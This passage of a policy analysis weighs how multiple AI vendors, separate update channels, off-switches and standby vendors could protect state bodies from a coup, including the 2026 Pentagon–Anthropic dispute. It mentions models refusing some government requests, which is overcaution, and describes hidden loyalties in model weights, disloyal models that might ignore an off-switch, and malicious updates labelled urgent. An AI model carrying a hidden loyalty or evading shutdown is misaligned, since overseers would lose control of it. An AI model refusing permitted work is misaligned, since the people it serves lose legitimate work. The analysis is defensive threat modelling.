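Three further precautions would help. The first is independent administrators, staff at each body who control its accounts and do not answer to the vendor or to the other bodies. They can't detect a loyalty hidden in a model's weights, but they decide what the model may do. If the police's administrators let the model draft patrol orders but allow only a sergeant to send them, a corrupted model can suggest bad orders but can't issue them.

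With separate update channels, each body decides when to install a new model. If the police install a compromised model three months after the army, a plotter who acts during those months will have compromised only the army. A patient plotter, however, will wait until both have installed it.

The power to disconnect software matters once somebody notices something is wrong. Forethought wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that people control and that works independently of the model's training, since a disloyal model might otherwise ignore it. Disconnecting an office's software helps only if the staff can still do the work without it. Police who have forgotten how to assign patrols without the software may hesitate to turn it off, even when they suspect something is wrong with it.

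### One government over every vendor

Vendors that share no code or staff may still have to please the same government. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the American executive branch awards contracts to AI companies, grants or withholds export licences for chips, enforces competition law and decides which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. The foundation fears that companies will learn to anticipate what an administration wants without being told. Several vendors' models might then favour the same official. All the government bodies now able to test for such favouritism belong to the executive branch, so the foundation wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside it.

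This argument rests on incentives, and the foundation gives no example of an AI company planting such a loyalty. But a plotter who already runs the government may not have to subvert the vendors one at a time.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can openly pressure a vendor. On 25 September 2026 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold one of the two "supply-chain risk" designations against the company, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought the designation reasonable and accepted the Pentagon's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation.

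The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, a week before the export order against Anthropic, turns that concern into general policy. It orders national security agencies to obtain advanced models from multiple vendors. It also tells them to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on unless the government knows and approves. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, as far as the law allows, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

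The approval rule is a sensible defence against the engineer at vendor A, who could no longer put a corrupted model into an unannounced update. It would not protect against a loyalty that government testers missed. It also removes one of the few ways a vendor could stop a government from misusing its product.

Having many vendors protects a government from a disloyal one, but it weakens that check further by making it easier to replace a vendor that objects to an abuse. Forethought counted on contract terms as a restraint because a government cannot rewrite them by itself. The Pentagon did not need to rewrite Anthropic's terms because it could move the work to Anthropic's competitors.

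Vendors still have some bargaining power. The National Security Agency was reportedly still using Anthropic's Claude Mythos in June, and the memorandum's waivers would allow that use to continue, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a contract that prohibits the deliberate surveillance of Americans. But a vendor can enforce such a term only if it knows how its customer uses the model, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid vendors from keeping any data.

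### An order from the head of government

Now suppose that nobody has tampered with the three vendors' products. The head of government has lost an election and orders all five bodies to help cancel the result. The army is to surround parliament, the police to arrest the winners, the interior ministry to cut the phone network, the courts to approve the arrests and the central bank to freeze the opposition's accounts.

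A head of government doesn't need to compromise any platform, however the state has divided its bodies among vendors, because the orders really do come from the head of government. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that under current law it might be entirely legal to build military robots that simply follow the head of state's instructions. In that case, five bodies using different vendors would each have reliable tools for carrying out an illegal order.

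Vendor diversity could help slightly if vendors had trained their models to refuse such orders and one model refused where another did not. That works only if each body is tied to its own model. Where staff can choose among several, as on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, they can give the task to the most compliant one. A model trained to follow the law also needs a way to determine what the law is, and in a constitutional crisis different authorities will give it conflicting accounts.

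So far, most refusals have come from people. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Various commanders refused orders, which Forethought thinks probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Legislators also obstructed him by meeting and voting against martial law within hours. But the commanders were part of the chain of command he was trying to use, and they could recognise an order they should not carry out. Replacing them with obedient software would have removed that judgement, even if the army had bought the software from more than one company.

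The precautions that help against a vendor's insider work differently against a government. Independent administrators are valuable if the head of government cannot dismiss them. A central bank whose own staff control its user accounts can refuse to freeze anyone's money, but if the bank relies on the interior ministry for its logins, the ministry may lock its staff out. Separate update channels stop the government from changing the instructions of every institution's model overnight through an order to one vendor, as long as each institution can reject the change.

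The power to disconnect can help either side. The courts could use it to leave a network that the government controls, but if the head of government holds the switches for all five bodies, the government can disconnect any body that resists.

Forethought also proposes limiting how much autonomous force one person can command and requiring several people to authorise its use. If an order needs five signatures, and each official independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 41%. Like the figures for platforms, this one depends on independence. A head of government who appointed all five officials for their loyalty may get five signatures as easily as one.

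## What diversity costs and when it is worth paying

A state that buys from three vendors instead of one pays more every year to guard against an attack that may never come. The arrangement also takes up staff time, causes delays and makes it harder for people to work together. These effects are more difficult to count than the extra spending, which appears on invoices.

### Licences, approvals and skilled staff

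Vendors usually charge for business software by the user, so the state would not pay twice for each judge if it moved the courts to a different product. But it may lose volume discounts. British public bodies spent £9.9 billion with cloud companies and their resellers, so each percentage point of discount lost on that spending would cost £99 million. Competition may recover some of that money, because a customer that already uses two vendors can credibly threaten to move work from one to the other. The bill rises much faster if every employee gets every product, and that arrangement also protects the state least against a plotter.

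Each new vendor also brings work that has to be done however few people use its product. Before a product can handle secret material, somebody has to examine the company and test the software. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes an estimate from Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months. A state with three vendors needs three such reviews, and it can run them at the same time only if it has enough qualified reviewers.

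Diversity also gives staff more to learn. Schneier warned that administrators who look after several products tend to know each one less well. Users of AI models face a similar problem. Scientific American points out that each model goes wrong in its own way, so people who have learned one model's faults must start again with the next.

Using several vendors can also slow patching. Suppose a team needs two days to test a patch, and three vendors each publish an urgent one on the same morning. If the team tests them one at a time, it finishes the last after six days, and the institutions waiting for that patch stay exposed four days longer than they would with a single vendor. Hiring three teams removes the delay but triples the wage bill. AI models need more testing than ordinary patches because a new version replaces the whole model. According to the court order, the Pentagon and its cloud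 providers test every new version of Claude before anyone can use it in operations.

### Converters and lost connections

Institutions on different platforms need converters, programs that translate files and messages between different products' formats. If every pair of platforms needs its own converter, three platforms need three converters, five need ten, and n need n × (n − 1) ÷ 2. An agreed common format reduces the number to one per platform.

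A converter can itself give an attacker a way in. Someone who controls it might alter an arrest warrant on its way from the courts to the police without compromising either body's platform. In 2026, attackers twice corrupted LiteLLM, a library that did a similar job for AI models.

With three independent platforms split 2, 2 and 1, the plotter in the invented state has a 2.8% chance of capturing three bodies in a year. Now suppose that a single converter joins all three platforms, that whoever controls it controls every body, and that it has a 5% chance of compromise. The plotter's chance becomes

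0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 0.077

or 7.7%, not far below the 10% for a single platform. With a converter at 7.4%, the benefit of using three vendors disappears entirely. This is a worst case. A converter that only passes messages in a fixed format, and holds no administrator's password, would give an attacker much less.

The state also loses network effects, the extra value a product has because many other people use it. An official who moves from the police to the interior ministry can start work at once if both use the same software, and either can run automated tasks built by the other. One American official told Vincent that a private Claude account at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing connections, since the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal could not read an inbox or run AI agents. One person's estimate is weak evidence of how large the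 loss is, but it illustrates how much a tool's value can depend on what it connects to.

### Divided armies in battle

Rulers who divide their armies to prevent coups face a similar drawback in wartime. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, found that states that had coup-proofed more than their opponents fought worse on the battlefield. Their explanation was that coup-proofing harms soldiers' leadership and initiative and makes it harder for units to coordinate.

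The measure compares two opponents, so a coup-proofed army does not necessarily fight badly enough to lose. If both governments distrust their officers equally, their armies are equally handicapped. The study also covers coup-proofing as a whole, including practices with no counterpart in software, such as promoting loyal officers over able ones. A government that wants three vendors can still choose three good products. Only the coordination problem clearly applies to software, so the military result probably overstates the harm that division alone would do.

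Government forces tend to do worse the farther they are from the capital. *Capital gains*, a study published in May 2026, argues that the strength of this effect depends on how much the ruler counterbalances. If that is right, an average for a whole army can hide large differences between a division near the palace and a garrison on the border.

Software costs are also uneven, because they arise mainly when work crosses from one platform to another. The police and the courts exchange documents every day, while the army and the central bank rarely need to. If the state splits its five bodies across three platforms in groups of 2, 2 and 1, it can put the police and the courts on the same platform and avoid many document conversions. If the five bodies are equal, the plotter's chance is 2.8% whichever ones share a platform.

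Rulers may also spend money to make up for lost strength. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, which used worldwide data from 1970 to 2001, found that leaders who had coup-proofed turned to alliances and to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons when they faced threats from abroad. Office workers find substitutes too. If the police and the courts cannot open each other's files, some of their staff will probably send them through private email accounts, which adds a risk nobody planned for.

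### Why the Pentagon and Anthropic parted

The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 shows what leaving an AI vendor can involve. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and its developer, Anthropic, won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Until the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Claude was the only AI service allowed to handle the Pentagon's classified information, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*.

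That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on use. The company gave up most of them but kept the two bans that led to the break.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that fire without human control. The company also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it preferred one.

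The Pentagon held that the law and military commanders, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. Emil Michael, the under secretary, also feared losing access to Claude during a fight. After American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in January, Anthropic asked Palantir, a data company whose military software used Claude, whether the model had been used in the operation. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a warning. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he described his shock at finding the Pentagon "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

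On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to end all business with it. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its organisations 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Claude.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own vendors, but not that it could impose the wider ban. She also noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

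According to her order, Anthropic could not read, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. The limits on use existed only in the contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Training could still have left a hidden fault in Claude, as it could in any vendor's model.

The appeals court in Washington gave more weight to the danger of refusals when it upheld the other designation. The ordinary commercial version of Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, although Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of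 Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Each side had a point, but about a different danger. Anthropic could not switch off an installed model, so the fear of a remote shutdown had little basis. A model that refuses an order is a real problem for a commander, and using a second vendor is a sensible response. Neither danger required the government to stop unrelated companies from dealing with Anthropic.

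On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

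### Seven months to remove one model

The removal went ahead despite the legal dispute, but it started slowly. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and automated tasks built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. To switch models, Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software, according to a source quoted in Air Force Times. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others deliberately delayed the switch because they were still using Claude or expected a settlement.

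Accounts differ on when the military finished moving off Claude. Michael told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) relays a BBC report that cites several sources saying the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. Both could be true if the last uses were outside Maven. According to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), the BBC reported at the start of October that the Pentagon had finally stopped. That was about seven months after the order and a month past the deadline.

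The Pentagon had other vendors to turn to. It made a deal with OpenAI at the end of February, and by May it had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Michael told Vincent that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. In March, however, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok's answers were inconsistent. Michael was defending his own decision, and the contractor had seen staff become comfortable with Claude only recently. Neither offered test results. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement.

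Most of the move took less time than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had predicted for certification. Few customers could move that fast, because few have a president's order behind them and several leading AI companies competing for the work. But the Pentagon also had to move during a war, at a time it had not chosen.

The case is good evidence for keeping a second vendor ready, but weaker evidence for using several vendors every day. Certification, retraining and rebuilding automated tasks accounted for much of the difficulty of leaving Claude, and a state that runs three platforms has to do that kind of work for all of them.

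### The break-even for five bodies

If each platform has a 10% chance of being compromised in a year, the average loss is half an institution a year, however the institutions are spread across platforms. So if losing three institutions together did exactly three times the harm of losing one, spreading them over several vendors would not reduce the average harm, and the added cost would be wasted. Diversity is worth its cost only if losing three together does more than three times the harm of losing one, as it would if it let a plotter take over the state.

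Call that extra harm T and the added yearly cost C. Moving from one platform to three lowers the chance of a takeover from 10% to 2.8%, a gain of 7.2 percentage points. It is worth paying for if

0.072 × T > C

Suppose each additional vendor costs £100 million a year in licences, staff and converters. Two more vendors then cost £200 million a year, which is worth paying only if T exceeds £2.8 billion. Most governments would put the loss of the state far above that.

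| Vendors | Split of the five bodies | Added cost a year | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | £0 | 10% |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | £100 million | 10% |
| 3 | 2, 2 and 1 | £200 million | 2.8% |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1 and 1 | £300 million | 2.8% |
| 5 | 1 each | £400 million | 0.86% |

A state that stops at two vendors spends £100 million and gains no protection against a takeover, though it may gain some against an outage or a withdrawal. A fourth vendor also adds no protection against a takeover unless the state adds a fifth. Going from three vendors to five costs another £200 million and gains only 1.9 percentage points, so T has to exceed about £10 billion for the move to be worthwhile.

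These figures assume that running more platforms leaves each one as safe as before. If administrators know each product less well, the gain shrinks quickly. The next table keeps three vendors and varies only the chance that each platform is compromised.

| Chance of compromise for each of three platforms | Chance of a takeover | Bodies lost in an average year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.5 |
| 12% | 4.0% | 0.6 |
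| 15% | 6.1% | 0.75 |
| 19.6% | 10% | 0.98 |

If each vendor's platform has a 19.6% chance of being compromised in a year, the three-vendor state is as likely to suffer a takeover as a state whose single platform has a 10% chance. It also has nearly twice as many bodies compromised in an average year, and it pays for the additional vendors.

Thin expertise can make diversity not worth its cost well before that point. Suppose losing any body costs £1 billion in repairs and disruption. At 15%, the state loses an extra quarter of a body a year on average, which costs £250 million on top of the £200 million for the vendors. The chance of a takeover falls by only 3.9 percentage points, so T must exceed about £11.5 billion, four times the earlier figure. If the £200 million could instead pay for much better administrators on one platform, a government should compare that option too.

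The 10% starting figure matters even more, and it is invented. If each platform had a 0.1% chance of compromise in a year, three vendors would reduce the chance of a takeover by about 0.1 percentage points, and T would have to exceed £200 billion. The calculation also assumes that a plotter who controls the platforms of three bodies always succeeds. If such plots succeed one time in ten and ordinary losses stay the same, every break-even value of T for a takeover rises tenfold.

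A government therefore cannot use this table alone to find the right number of vendors. It can put in its own costs, work out how likely and how harmful a takeover would have to be to justify more vendors, and judge whether those figures are believable. More vendors may well be worth paying for in systems that send orders to troops, but not in those that book meeting rooms.

### Cheaper partial measures

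Several precautions cost less than giving whole institutions different vendors. These precautions protect against different events, so a state that fears one event may waste money on protection against another.

| Measure | Event it mainly addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open standards | Withdrawal, by making it cheaper to leave | Compromise of the platform in use |
| A tested standby vendor | Outage and withdrawal | A compromise that nobody notices |
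| Separated networks | A compromise spreading from one body to others | A bad update sent to every body |
| Staggered updates | A faulty update, or a malicious one that someone soon detects | A back door that stays hidden |
| Diversity for critical functions only | A compromise aimed at taking over the state | Loss of routine services |

Open standards let a customer move its files to another vendor, and they reduce the number of converters needed. They help less with AI models, because prompts and automated tasks written for one model may behave differently with another. Palantir could therefore not have avoided its rebuilding work by using a common file format.

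A tested standby is a second product that has already passed its security review and that staff have practised using. Suppose a ministry spends £1 billion a year on staff, and a forced change of vendor cuts their output by 10% for seven months, roughly the time the Pentagon needed. The lost work is worth about £58 million. If a standby shortened the disruption to one month, it would save £50 million each time. With a 5% chance of a forced change in any year, the standby is worth up to £2.5 million a year. The ministry should keep it disconnected from live files until it is needed, so that it does not give attackers a second way in.

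Separating networks matters most when the five bodies accept one another's logins, because one breach can then give an attacker access to all of them. Removing the shared logins may protect the state more than changing its vendors. But it does little to prevent an attack by an employee of a vendor that supplies all five, because that employee can reach each body through the vendor's updates.

Staggering updates can keep an attack below the capture threshold even when all five bodies use the same vendor. The state could allow no more than two bodies to run a new version until it has been in use for a month. A corrupted update that acts immediately would then reach at most two bodies, and the plotter needs three. But if the state lets urgent security patches skip the wait, a dishonest employee at the vendor can label a malicious update urgent. Having someone outside the vendor confirm the emergency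 would make that harder.

The last measure in the table keeps most of the benefit of full diversity for much less money. The state would leave ordinary email, personnel records and document editing on one platform. It would use different vendors only for the few systems that could stop a takeover, such as those that soldiers use to check that an order is genuine, courts use to publish rulings and the central bank uses to block payments. If those systems account for a tenth of the added cost, using three vendors adds £20 million a year instead of £200 million, and T has to exceed only about £280 million at the original 10%.

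That saving depends on keeping the critical systems out of reach of the ordinary platform. If an administrator of the shared email service can reset the password of the officer who confirms orders, a plotter can attack the email service instead of the special system. The state also has to choose the right functions to protect. These may include routine ones such as payroll, because a plotter who can stop soldiers' wages may be able to pressure units that would otherwise resist.
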